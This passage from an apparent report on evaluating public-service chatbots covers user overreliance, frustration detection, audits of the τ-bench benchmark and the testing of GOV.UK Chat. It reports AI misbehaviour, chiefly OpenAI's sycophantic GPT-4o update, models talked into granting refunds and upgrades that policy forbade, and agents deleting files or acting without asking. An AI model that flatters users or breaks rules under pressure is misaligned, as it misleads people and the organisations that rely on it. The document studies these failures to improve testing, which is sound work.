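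An interviewer should therefore show people concrete examples, though some may say a plausible example happened to them when it didn't. The users also rated the most serious failures as the hardest to notice. This is only their opinion, but if they're right, a team that waits for users to report failures will hear least about the most serious ones.

### Trusting without checking

Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured how often people accept a chatbot's wrong answers. In three experiments, 1,372 people answered questions adapted from a test in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. They could consult a chatbot, and hidden instructions determined whether it gave a right or wrong answer. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that in an experiment with 359 people, those who used the chatbot followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right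 and 79.8% when it was wrong.

These people rejected 20.2% of the wrong advice and 7.3% of the right advice. They would score only 0.13 out of 1 on Luo and Gao's net detection rate. People may be more careful when their own money or health is at stake, but a team shouldn't rely on users to catch a chatbot's errors.

Adding links to sources helps only if people open them. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students engaged most with ChatGPT's references, but hovered over them only about 22% of the time and clicked about 12%. They still mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5. Ordinary users may check even less, because nobody has asked them to judge accuracy. In *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), a study of people using both web search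 and a chatbot, no participant asked the chatbot for its sources.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests tracking source clicks and follow-up questions. Clicks are easy to log, but they don't show that the person found the right answer. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that answered three of them wrongly. A browser extension recorded which other pages they visited. Consulting another AI tool was associated with higher accuracy, but ordinary web searching wasn't.

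Some people in that experiment always checked and others never did. Whether they checked depended more on how much they already trusted chatbots than on the answer itself, so a team can't assume that a suspicious-looking answer will make people check. The researchers also assigned the chatbot's tone at random, and people agreed with wrong answers more often when it was warm than when it was neutral. A team that makes its chatbot friendlier should test again whether users notice its mistakes.

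More detailed logs can show how people use an answer. For *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 77 people work with a chatbot to summarise an article, plan a trip to Copenhagen and rank items by their usefulness for survival. They planted errors in the chatbot's replies, such as wrong admission prices, and measured how much these errors affected the work people handed in.

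In the trip task, people who kept many of the errors typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often a whole paragraph at once. People who kept few pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text afterwards. Some of them also began by reading the task carefully. A chat transcript contains none of this, so a team would also have to record clicks, scrolling and pasting.

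Follow-up questions were a poor sign of scepticism, since some people hesitated and asked the chatbot more but still accepted the wrong answer. The researchers had told the chatbot to defend its errors, which made people more likely to accept them.

These patterns are useful leads but not yet a reliable way to detect failures. Liu and colleagues kept only patterns whose error scores didn't differ significantly between two sets of data, and a small group can pass that test because it has too little data to reveal a difference. The 15-minute limit on each task may also have encouraged pasting.

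A usability test can measure misplaced trust more directly by planting an error. For one task, a council could have its chatbot give the wrong deadline and link to the page that shows the correct one. The moderator would note who opens the link and who writes down the wrong date, then ask participants why and tell them the correct deadline.

### Long answers and unwanted questions

Newer models may give people more to read than they want. Potts and Sudhof compared old ChatGPT replies with newer models' replies to the same messages. Language models labelled 17% of the old replies and 28% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies as "over-delivered". Potts and Sudhof think longer answers may explain the difference, but no users read the new replies.

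Answer length is the easiest proxy to calculate, but it can't show whether a reply is too long for the person reading it. Some of Shome's participants wanted only the agent's final result, while others wanted progress updates so they could monitor it. People in both groups found the logs hard to read because the important steps were buried among minor ones, a problem that cutting every update to 50 words would not fix.

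The time before the user's next message also gives some evidence of whether they read the reply. Adults read about 240 words a minute, so a 300-word reply takes about 75 seconds. If a parent writes back after 15 seconds, she has probably read about 60 words or skimmed the rest. A long pause is harder to interpret, because she may be reading carefully, struggling with the text or feeding the baby. Timing can therefore identify replies that people skip, but a moderator is needed to find replies that people read and still can't use.

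Too many questions can also put people off. In the Reddit reports, 1.2% of failures were agents asking when they should have carried on, and 4.2% were agents taking consequential actions without asking. The real difference may be smaller, because people are more likely to post about a deleted file than about an unnecessary question. Some of Shome's participants wanted to be asked more, as did the people with health questions in the study by Sayres and colleagues.

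Unnecessary questions can also make people miss important ones. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people approve so many requests that they stop paying attention to them. Logs record every approval and how long it took, and a one-second approval of a detailed request is a warning sign. But someone who approves everything may agree with every request. A team can distinguish inattention from agreement by including a request that the participant ought to refuse, such as cancelling the wrong appointment.

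### Giving up without complaint

A customer who gives up often stops typing without saying so. *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers* (Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2025) examines this in text chats with human staff. Customers can type their question while they wait in the queue. If an employee then answers and the customer writes nothing more, the timestamps look the same whether the customer read the answer or had already left.

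Across 17 companies, these ambiguous cases made up between 3% and 70% of conversations, averaging 22%. At one American telecoms company they made up 24.4%, and a model that read the text classified about half of them as customers who had left. By that estimate, 71.3% of the customers who abandoned the queue left silently, so a company that counted only those who closed the chat window would have missed most of them.

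Waiting for customers to say goodbye doesn't solve this, because many who got help also leave without a closing message (*Closing the Service*, 2026).

Chatbots make silence even harder to interpret. They answer at once, so people rarely leave because of a queue, and those who leave may have been satisfied by the last reply. Of the ChatGPT conversations that Potts and Sudhof studied, 63% contained only one message from the user. The most common hidden failure they found was the "walkaway", in which the user leaves abruptly. But satisfied users also leave abruptly, so the labelling models had to infer from the rest of the conversation whether it had failed.

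What people do after a chat can be better evidence. Castellanos and colleagues note that some customers leave the chat and phone the company. If the council can link its chat and call records, with permission, a call about nursery hours within a day of a chat suggests that the chat didn't help. The linked records still miss parents who give up altogether, but in a usability test the moderator can ask participants who give up why they stopped.

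The people who do complain aren't typical. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used one language model to rate how skilfully people used ChatGPT, and others to label the failures.

| | Most skilled users | Least skilled users |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 64% | 24% |
| Share of those failures that the user visibly reacted to | 59% | 12% |
| Conversations with a visible failure (the two multiplied) | 38% | 3% |

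The most skilled users had less than three times as many failures as less skilled users, partly because they attempted harder tasks, but about 13 times as many visible failures. A team that fixed only what people complained about would therefore mostly fix problems reported by its most skilled users. But the study can't show that skill makes people complain, because the model rated users as more skilled if they questioned and refined the chatbot's answers.

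### Detecting frustration and rephrasing

Some users show that they are about to give up, and software can now detect many of them. Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues (2024), in *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!*, compared several detectors on 555 real conversations with an automated system that booked appointments and transferred people to the right department. Three experts had read the conversations and judged that the user was frustrated in about a third of them.

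| Detector | Frustrated conversations it caught | Share of its flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| List of insults, swear words and negative words | 1% | 100% |
| Sentiment model, whole conversation | 92% | 34% |
| Sentiment model, last message only | 58% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 74% |
| GPT-4o, given two examples | 66% | 92% |

The company was using the word list, which missed almost all of the frustration. People wrote about three words per message on average and tended to show frustration by repeating a request, not by swearing. The sentiment model often missed this repetition, and the system's own apologies caused it to make errors.

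GPT-4o was better at recognising repeated requests, but it also raised false alarms when people turned down several appointments in a row, which is a normal part of finding a suitable time. A simple count of repeated messages would produce the same false alarms.

Without examples, GPT-4o wrongly flagged 17% of the calm conversations. At that rate, if users were frustrated in only 50 of the council's 1,000 conversations, GPT-4o would flag about 48 of those and about 162 calm ones, so only 23% of its flags would be right. Staff could still read the 210 flagged transcripts much faster than all 1,000.

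The experts agreed only moderately with one another (0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They read the conversations but did not ask the customers, so the table shows how well each detector matches the experts' judgments, which may differ from how the customers felt.

A good detector would probably flag the conversation in which the mother rephrased her question about "the tax free hours" and then gave up, so finding that failure wouldn't require observing her in person. It would miss the mother waiting for her code, because she was satisfied until September.

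### Disability, low literacy and second languages

The people most likely to struggle with a chatbot are often missing from the research. In the survey by Mittal and colleagues, 97% of participants had at least a four-year degree. Liu and colleagues recruited at two universities, and Ouyang and Narechania tested only undergraduates. These studies probably understate the difficulties of a parent who reads slowly or is still learning English, but they can't show by how much.

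The usual automated check for difficult text is a reading-level formula. The Flesch–Kincaid formula estimates the American school grade at which someone could read a passage:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

Suppose the council's chatbot writes, "Apply by the end of August. You will then get a code to give to your nursery." This has 17 words, 2 sentences and 21 syllables, which gives a grade of about 2.3, the level of a child of seven or eight. But the reply could still mislead the mother who had filled in her nursery's form, because the formula only measures the length of words and sentences. The formula also misses short phrases such as "top up", which may be harder for someone learning English than a longer word that resembles one in her own language. High scores help identify replies to simplify, but the formula can't show whether people will understand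 the rest.

Evaluators can rarely tell from a log whether a user has a disability. Slow typing may come from a tremor, and misspellings from dyslexia, but either could also come from a parent using her phone with one hand. Software can check whether buttons have labels that a screen reader (a program that reads the screen aloud) can announce, and whether the text contrasts enough with the background. A page can pass both checks and still leave a blind parent unsure where a new reply begins or whether the chatbot has finished writing.

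Sun and colleagues cite work that uses language models to simulate people in accessibility evaluations. Such a simulation may find missing labels cheaply, but it may not show that a 300-word reply is too long for some users, because a model doesn't get tired or lose its place. The council should include parents who use screen readers and parents with low literacy in its usability tests, and let them use their own devices and settings.

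## Failures that usability testing misses

### Rare failures

Including these parents makes a usability test more realistic, but the test will still be small. Suppose 30 parents use the council's chatbot and all 30 leave with the right plan. If the chatbot really fails a share *p* of parents, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)^30. That chance is still 5% when *p* is 9.5%:

(1 − 0.095)^30 ≈ 0.05

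So 30 successes out of 30 are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 10%. When *n* people take part and nobody fails, the highest plausible failure rate is about 3/*n*. By this rule, the council would need about 300 parents with no failures to be reasonably sure that the chatbot fails fewer than one in a hundred. If one parent did fail, it would need about 475.

Many faults are rarer than that. If each of the 30 parents does five tasks, the council sees 150 attempts, and a fault that occurs once in a thousand conversations has only a 14% chance of appearing in them. An automated test of 10,000 conversations would almost certainly trigger the fault, probably about ten times. After release, a chatbot as busy as the ombudsman's, with one to two thousand interactions a month, would produce it once or twice a month.

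Running 10,000 automated tests can reveal a fault only if some of them contain whatever triggers it. If the chatbot goes wrong when a parent has two children at different nurseries, asking about one child 10,000 times won't reveal the problem. The tests also need a way to recognise failures. If 10 of the 10,000 conversations fail, a judge model that wrongly flags 1% of the good ones would produce about 100 false alarms, making the real failures hard to find.

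False alarms may be acceptable when searching for a serious enough failure. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, give the example of a coding agent that deletes a database. They recommend a search that misses as few cases as possible, because people can easily tell a real deletion from a false alarm.

### Errors that users can't see

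An observer with an answer key can tell when a parent has the wrong deadline. Errors are harder to spot when the chatbot acts for people, because the participant sees only what the chatbot writes. Kirgis and colleagues list earlier cases in which agents wrongly refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. A real customer might not notice such an error until her bank statement arrives.

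An outcome check can catch such errors, but people often approve of conversations that fail it. Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that users can't judge from a pleasant conversation whether the chatbot succeeded. Zhou and colleagues attribute more of the disagreement to the check, because it accepts only one final state of the database.

Choosing between these explanations requires knowing how often the check itself is wrong. Several teams have audited τ-bench and its successors to find out.

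### What audits of τ-bench found

Kirgis and colleagues examined the 50 airline tasks, using conversations with 13 models. They started with tasks that almost every model failed and tasks that stronger models failed relatively more often, since that pattern suggests a fault in the task. Two language models then compared failed conversations with the policy and the answer key, and the researchers checked every task themselves.

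Half of the tasks had a fault. In nine, the expected actions were inconsistent with the policy. Another eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading. One task, for example, relied on a tool that was meant to upgrade a passenger's cabin but changed only the price.

An Amazon team had separately audited the same tasks and flagged 24 of them. The two audits agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, so even careful auditors can disagree about nearly a fifth of them. *Benchmark*, Princeton HAL's leaderboard page for these tasks, now carries a warning that 24 have known issues.

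When Kirgis and colleagues removed the 25 faulty tasks, the average share of tasks that a model completed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, so models must have done this on fewer than 2% of the removed tasks. Some of this increase was to be expected, because the search for faulty tasks began with those that models nearly always failed. The number of faulty tasks is therefore better evidence against the check than the higher score.

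The retail check seems to be more accurate. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review one model's conversations on 112 τ²-bench tasks, which the paper labels as retail. The experts disagreed with the check on 11 tasks. It had wrongly failed eight conversations and wrongly passed three.

In one of the eight, the customer wanted to cancel two flight reservations and know the total cost of the others. The remaining reservations cost $402 and $306, and the chatbot correctly answered $708. The check failed this answer because it did not include $1,628, a total that counted reservations the customer was cancelling. The task is about flights, so the retail label is unreliable. Vaghasiya and colleagues were also introducing their own benchmark, which gave them a reason to find fault with other benchmarks, but anyone can verify the sum.

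τ-bench's makers have accepted many such criticisms. Sierra, the company where Yao and colleagues developed the benchmark, corrected wrong expected actions and ambiguous tasks in τ³-bench, using the Amazon audit and suggestions from other outsiders.

The check can also be far too lenient. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the original airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones. When the right response to a request is to refuse it, the database should stay unchanged, so an agent that never replies passes. Similarly, in one of the wrong passes that Vaghasiya and colleagues found, a customer asked to return two orders, and the chatbot handed the conversation to a human without returning anything.

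### How far each explanation is right

The audits allow a rough estimate of how many chatbot failures people missed in the first Zhou study. Three people did each task, so the 25 faulty airline tasks produced 75 conversations. Suppose the check wrongly failed all 75, as well as 7% of the 345 retail conversations, the rate in the audit by Vaghasiya and colleagues. That makes about 100 wrongly failed conversations. People approved of about 127 conversations that failed the check, so even if these included all 100, there were about 27 in which the chatbot failed and the person didn't realise.

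This estimate favors the participants, since the check probably passed some of the 75. But the retail audit covered a later version of the tasks, and the original may have had more errors. Faulty answer keys could therefore explain much of the disagreement, though probably not all of it.

Sometimes the check passed a conversation but the participant said the chatbot hadn't completed the task. Some of these disagreements come from correct refusals. The check passed 81% of the conversations in which participants answered that the chatbot hadn't completed the task because of a policy it had clearly explained.

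Bodhwani and colleagues' preferred explanation is most convincing for the chatbots they broke on purpose, because an error in the answer key cannot explain why raters liked a chatbot that always stopped before finishing. They also analysed maths-tutoring conversations from Dou and colleagues' study, in which users rated their own conversations. Users gave 31 conversations at least 8 out of 10, and 12 of those ended with a wrong answer. There is little room for dispute about the right answer to a maths problem, but the sample is small, and a user who made a mistake of their own might still fairly give the tutor a high rating.

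Their airline results are weaker evidence. When a language model judged conversations as a shopper might, 62.1% of the airline conversations it rated satisfying had failed the check, compared with 24.1% of the retail ones. Airline tasks may be harder, but their answer keys have also been found faulty more often.

A team can settle most individual cases if it has saved the customer's goal, the policy, the tool calls and the final database. For each failed conversation, Kirgis and colleagues first ask whether the chatbot broke the written policy, then whether it reasonably did what the customer asked. If the chatbot passes both checks, they look for a fault in the answer key, such as a conflict with the policy or an instruction that allows several readings.

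Language models can apply these questions, but they find too many faults. GPT-5 flagged 35 of the 50 airline tasks, and Kirgis and colleagues disagreed with 12 of those flags. A person should therefore make the final decision.

Showing the customer what actually happened would also help. In an earlier example, a simulated customer approved the wrong lamp. A real customer could look at the lamp in her order and say whether she still wants it.

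| Did the chatbot follow the policy? | Does the customer still approve after seeing the result? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The check was too narrow, so correct the answer key |
| Yes | No | The chatbot failed and its messages misled the customer |
| No | Yes | The customer is happy with something the company shouldn't have given her |
| No | No | The chatbot failed |

### Failures that people like

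Usability testing misses failures that users like. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests the update passed. Its results on automated tests in areas such as maths, coding and personality were generally good. In an A/B test that compared ratings, preferences and usage, the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it.

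Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model before release, said that the updated model's behaviour felt slightly off. Some were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody had explicitly asked them to look for. None of the automated tests required for release measured sycophancy either. OpenAI trusted the positive results from users and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

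The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday, the company had concluded from its monitoring that something was wrong, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. OpenAI thinks this probably contributed, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The A/B test also relied partly on users' ratings and preferences. If people reward agreement, this kind of test will favour the same fault that the training encouraged.

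OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests and allow problems with a model's behaviour to block a release even when users' ratings were good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to consider an early trial phase for volunteers. These changes sound sensible, but the account omits how many testers had objected and how often such doubts turn out to be unfounded. A team that delayed a release whenever one tester felt uneasy might delay many good ones.

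An ordinary usability test could easily have missed the problem too, since participants would probably have liked the new version. Suppose a mother tells the council's chatbot, "I've done the nursery's form so I'm all set, right?" and it congratulates her on being so organised. She would leave happy and rate it highly. An observer with an answer key would see the mistake, but only if a participant happened to state a wrong belief and ask for agreement.

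Once the team knows about the problem, software can test for it by sending the chatbot each question twice, once worded neutrally and once with the user's wrong belief included, and comparing the answers. The chatbot is being sycophantic if it explains the government application when a parent asks neutrally but reassures a parent who states the mistaken belief.

### Deliberate misuse

Participants in a usability test generally try to do what the moderator asks. Some real customers will try to cheat the company, but participants are unlikely to spend the session doing that, and they might be embarrassed to try it in front of an observer.

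Kirgis and colleagues studied 13 airline tasks in which the simulated customer was instructed to push for something the policy forbade. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores for completing tasks reliably, but the customer persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to break the policy about four times as often. These breaches gave customers credits, refunds or upgrades they weren't entitled to. A judge model identified the breaches, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

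An outcome check would mark these conversations as failures, but its total score doesn't distinguish a chatbot that gives money away from one that forgets to add a bag to a booking. Satisfaction ratings would be even more misleading, because a customer who has persuaded the chatbot to give her a refund she wasn't owed is likely to be very satisfied.

People can be good at finding such weaknesses when that is their job. OpenAI uses red teams, made up of people inside and outside the company who deliberately attack a system. Red teaming also relies on people, but it needs different participants and instructions from a usability test. Once an attack succeeds, software can repeat it in hundreds of wordings to check whether a fix works.

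### Regressions between releases

A usability test's results come from the version that people used. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, and a council that rents its model from a company like OpenAI might get a new version without asking. Repeating the usability test after each update would be expensive, and small tests often miss changes. If a chatbot's true success rate fell from 90% to 80%, the council would need to test each version with about 200 parents to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual level of statistical significance.

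Testing each change separately isn't enough either. OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI initially thought the combination may have made the model sycophantic. Software can rerun a set of conversations on the combined version before anyone uses it.

The cheapest such test checks only whether each conversation reached a normal end. When Bodhwani and colleagues deliberately cut conversations short, this free check ranked the versions about as well as a judge model did. But in their main comparison, only 3.5% of 1,485 failures had ended early, so a team that relied on this check would have missed nearly all of them.

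Automated tests can also appear to show a regression that didn't happen. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran LiveMCPBench, a benchmark for agents that use many different tools, 23 times with the same set-up. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. The agent's behaviour varied between runs, and a language model rewrote the judge's criteria each time. A team that ran the benchmark once before and once after an update could easily mistake random variation for a serious decline.

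### Harm that builds over weeks

A one-hour session also can't show what happens when someone uses a chatbot every day. OpenAI said in its first statement about the sycophantic update, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an MIT Media Lab and OpenAI trial of longer use. For four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT daily and exchanged more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

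People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people by the end of the study. The voice versions at first seemed better than text for loneliness and dependence, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. A team that tested only brief use might have chosen a voice version for this advantage without seeing it shrink.

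The trial doesn't show that heavy use caused the loneliness. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot but not the amount of use, and lonely people may have talked to it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether people would have been better off not using one. Automated tests couldn't answer these questions either, because a simulated user can't become lonely.

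The council's chatbot is unlikely to make anyone emotionally dependent, but its advice can do harm long after the conversation. A moderator can predict some of this harm by asking parents what they plan to do. But if a parent understands everything during the session and then forgets the deadline, the moderator would only find out by calling later.

### Effects of the session itself

A test session can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure, most obviously when participants are role-playing. The people in the study by Zhou and colleagues had no money at stake, so their approval is weaker evidence of success than a real customer's would be.

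The test software can also distort participants' feedback. In the same study, the chat window showed some of the chatbot's intermediate steps, such as searches and checks, so some participants found the replies wordy. A company that took this as a complaint about its chatbot might shorten replies that were already short enough.

Besides making people read more carefully, an observer can put them off asking embarrassing questions. If a parent worries that she has claimed too much Universal Credit, she might ask the chatbot about it at midnight but not in front of a council employee. The test would then not show how the chatbot answers that question.

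Volunteers may also be more confident with chatbots than the general public. The participants in the first Zhou study came from Prolific, a website that pays people to do online studies, so they were used to following instructions on a screen. The council would have a similar problem if it advertised for people to "test our new chatbot", because parents who dislike chatbots would be less likely to reply.

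Who volunteers can greatly affect the measured failure rate. Suppose a fifth of parents are uneasy with chatbots and fail half the time, while the others fail 10% of the time. The overall failure rate is 18%, but if uneasy parents make up only a twentieth of the volunteers, the expected rate in the test is 12%. Recruiting more volunteers in the same way would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be centred on 12%. The 3/*n* rule has the same weakness, because it gives an upper limit on the failure rate only for people like those who took part.

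## Combining the methods

The British government has tested one of its chatbots, GOV.UK Chat, with almost all of these methods. The chatbot uses RAG to answer questions from the guidance on GOV.UK, the government's website. The Government Digital Service, which runs the site, built the first prototype in July 2023 and officially launched the chatbot in the GOV.UK phone app in May 2026.

### How the government tested GOV.UK Chat

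The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes automated tests, expert review and live monitoring. Developers used the automated tests to check each change. According to DSIT, the government's technology department, one test set paired example user questions with ideal answers. A judge model scored how much of each reply was correct, how much of the necessary information it contained, whether it was relevant and whether the retrieved pages supported it. Another set tested how the chatbot sorted messages, since a greeting, a request for advice and a question about passports each need a different response.

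The Government Digital Service's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) explains that, for the expert review, specialists at HMRC (the tax authority) scored answers for accuracy and content designers wrote example answers for comparison. Red teams from across government tried to make the chatbot misbehave. In live monitoring, software tracks real conversations and flags possible problems for people to review.

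The team tested the chatbot with increasingly large groups of people. In 2023, it ran three internal phases, then tested with a dozen users, and then invited 1,000 people, according to the Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). In a later pilot on the website, 10,136 users asked 23,838 questions. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists how the team studied them.

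| Method in the web pilot | Amount |
|---|---|
| Remote usability tests | 99, each with five timed tasks |
| Diaries | 15 people for a week, plus 30 hours of video interviews and observation |
| Survey | 576 responses |
| Scoring by hand | 419 conversations and 1,084 question-and-answer pairs |
| Analysis of users' paths through the service | 4,764 journeys |
| Close reading | 29 conversations |

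In a second pilot, the chatbot ran in the app for four weeks, and 641 people asked it 2,670 questions. The team also observed 12 people, analysed 45 survey responses and collected feedback from 144 people on answers given at four speeds.

### Which method found what

The chatbot's accuracy score rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. Both experts and automated tools contributed to the scores, but the Government Digital Service doesn't say which of them found the faults whose fixes raised accuracy. It also credits better language models, so some of the improvement might have happened without any testing.

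The chatbot answers only 88% of in-scope questions. If the 90% accuracy figure covers only answered questions, about 79% of in-scope questions got an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90). The average could also hide low accuracy on one topic. If tax made up a fifth of the questions and the chatbot got 75% of those right, 94% accuracy on the rest would still give 90% overall. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports lower accuracy on tax questions, though from a much smaller sample.

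In the web pilot, some people worded their questions in ways that the chatbot couldn't answer with confidence, and some of them got no answer. The team then enabled the chatbot to ask clarifying questions. The Government Digital Service doesn't say which method revealed the problem. Scoring by hand, watching people or reading the 29 conversations could each have done so. An earlier warning came in 2023, when the few invented answers mostly followed ambiguous or inappropriate questions.

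Research with users showed that some people overestimated GOV.UK Chat's accuracy because they trusted GOV.UK. The Government Digital Service's *How we’re designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) describes three false beliefs: some users thought answers would be wrong only if they had asked badly, some thought answers from GOV.UK couldn't be wrong, and some thought they would spot any mistake. An automated test could have measured how often the chatbot was wrong, but not how often users expected it to be wrong.

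The team rewrote the introduction to explain that the chatbot could present false information confidently. Just under 80% of research participants then understood that its answers could be inaccurate. This was much higher than before, but the team had also reworded the question, which may explain some of the increase. The app has a different, shorter introduction, so the 80% may not apply to it. Someone who knows that a chatbot makes mistakes may still not check a particular answer.

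Software can measure the average wait for an answer, which was 10.7 seconds, but users have to judge whether that is too long. They found it acceptable, though their satisfaction rose when the team simulated faster answers. They also liked seeing the first part of an answer before the chatbot had finished writing it. This is hard to offer because the team would have to redesign the safety check that screens each reply before the user sees it.

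The results on saving time are less clear. Users told the Government Digital Service that the chatbot saved them time. DSIT says that, in research from the web pilot, it was faster and easier than browsing GOV.UK but only comparable to using the site's search, so people who already search may gain little. The 99 timed usability tests seem the most likely source of this comparison, but neither body says so in its account.

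Of the 45 app users who responded to a survey, 73% found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied, with a margin of error of about 13 or 14 points. Satisfaction was almost the same in the 2023 survey, at just under 65%, when the chatbot's answers were less accurate. The two groups and versions were too different for a firm conclusion, but a team that tracked only satisfaction might have concluded that little had improved.

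### The childcare error reported at launch

In May 2026, The Times reported on questions the tax expert Dan Neidle had put to the chatbot. *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (Horton, 2026) lists incorrect guidance on the income limit for Tax-Free Childcare among the reported errors. According to *The model is not the service* (Bearing & Course Advisory, 2026), the user asked what would happen to their eligibility if their income rose from £99,000 to £100,000. The chatbot reportedly answered that they would stay eligible because the scheme had no upper income limit that affected them at that level.

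The upper limit is £100,000 of expected adjusted net income, which is roughly taxable income from all sources minus items such as pension contributions. A person whose only income rose to exactly £100,000 would still be eligible, so the chatbot's conclusion could have been right. But £10 of bank interest would take them over the limit, and the reply gave them no reason to check.

Neidle called the answers misleading. The department says the chatbot responded appropriately, according to National Technology News' *UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot*. If the reply was reported accurately, Neidle has the better case, because the Government Digital Service's own criteria require a reply to include all necessary details, and someone £1,000 below an income limit needs to know the limit exists.

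A question set should have caught this failure. The guidance contains the limit, so software can generate questions about incomes just below, exactly at and just above it. The answer key would require every reply to state the limit and explain which income counts. A key that recorded only "still eligible" would have passed the reported reply. The team could use the same method for every other limit in the guidance and ask each question several times, in case the chatbot gets it right only sometimes.

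The other methods were much less likely to catch the error. Few participants in a usability test earn close to £100,000, and one who did would probably have been satisfied with the answer. Experts scoring real conversations would have seen the error only if someone had asked a similar question. A judge model that read the reply without the guidance could easily have passed it.

The test sets aren't public, so it's unclear whether the government's tests included such a question. If they did, the chatbot may have answered it correctly during testing. The team knew that about one answer in ten was inaccurate, often because it covered only part of a question, so the error is consistent with the overall measurement. But it shows why a team needs to know which answers make up that 10%.

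LITRG found a similar fault with the winter fuel payment, which people must repay if their total income is over £35,000. When someone with a £33,000 pension asked whether they would have to repay it, the chatbot began with a confident "No". It later suggested checking whether their income was over the limit, but someone who read only the first line could miss that other income also counts. The chatbot did better when told about £5,000 of bank interest, explaining the £10,000 limit for registering for a tax return and the other factors that might matter.

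### Listing failures by harm and by who could notice

A team can start by listing the failures it fears, how much harm each would do and who could notice it. The council's list might begin like this.

| Failure | Likely harm | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| The reply takes 20 seconds | Annoyance | The parent, immediately |
| The chatbot refuses a question it could answer | A phone call to the council | The parent, immediately |
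| It gives last year's number of free hours | A wrong household budget | Anyone with the current guide |
| It denies that there is an income limit | Money to pay back | A specialist, or software with the right answer key |
| The parent thinks she has already applied | A term without free hours | Someone who asks what she plans to do |

The council should spend most of its effort on serious failures that the parent can't notice herself. Complaints and ratings will give some warning of slow replies and refusals, but very little warning of the last two failures in the table.

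The next table shows which methods can find each kind of failure. "Detected" means a well-designed test usually finds the failure, and "partly" means it finds some cases or finds the failure only by chance. The ratings assume the answer key lists every necessary point, the judge sees the current guidance, and the moderator asks participants what they will do next. They also assume live monitoring doesn't include contacting people later.

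| Failure | Question set | Simulated users with a judge | Outcome check | Usability test | Live monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or outdated page | Detected | Partly | Missed | Partly | Partly |
| False statement or missing condition | Detected | Partly | Missed | Partly | Partly |
| Fault in one conversation in a thousand | Partly | Partly | Partly | Missed | Partly |
| Wrong refund or booking | Missed | Partly | Detected | Partly | Partly |
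| Chatbot misunderstands a vague request | Partly | Partly | Partly | Detected | Partly |
| Person misreads a correct reply | Missed | Missed | Missed | Detected | Missed |
| Person trusts a wrong answer | Missed | Missed | Missed | Detected | Partly |
| Person gives up | Missed | Partly | Partly | Detected | Partly |
| Replies too slow for people | Partly | Partly | Missed | Detected | Partly |
| Flattery that people enjoy | Detected | Partly | Missed | Partly | Partly |
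| Customer talks the chatbot into breaking a rule | Partly | Partly | Detected | Missed | Partly |
| Old fault returns after an update | Detected | Detected | Detected | Missed | Partly |
| Person forgets the deadline weeks later | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

These ratings are judgments, since no study has tested every combination. The outcome-check column doesn't apply to the council's chatbot, which only gives advice. A question set detects flattery only if someone has thought to include questions that invite it.

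### Watching a few people and keeping their words

The council should watch a few parents use a rough version of the chatbot before it builds a large test set. If it waits until the chatbot is nearly finished, its staff will already have written hundreds of test questions in their own vocabulary.

Observers should save each message exactly as the parent typed it, without correcting the spelling or filling in missing details. They should also note what the parent was trying to find out, because a team often has to guess this if it has only the transcript. A parent who types "nursery hours sept" might want the deadline or the number of hours, and the chatbot may need to respond differently to each.

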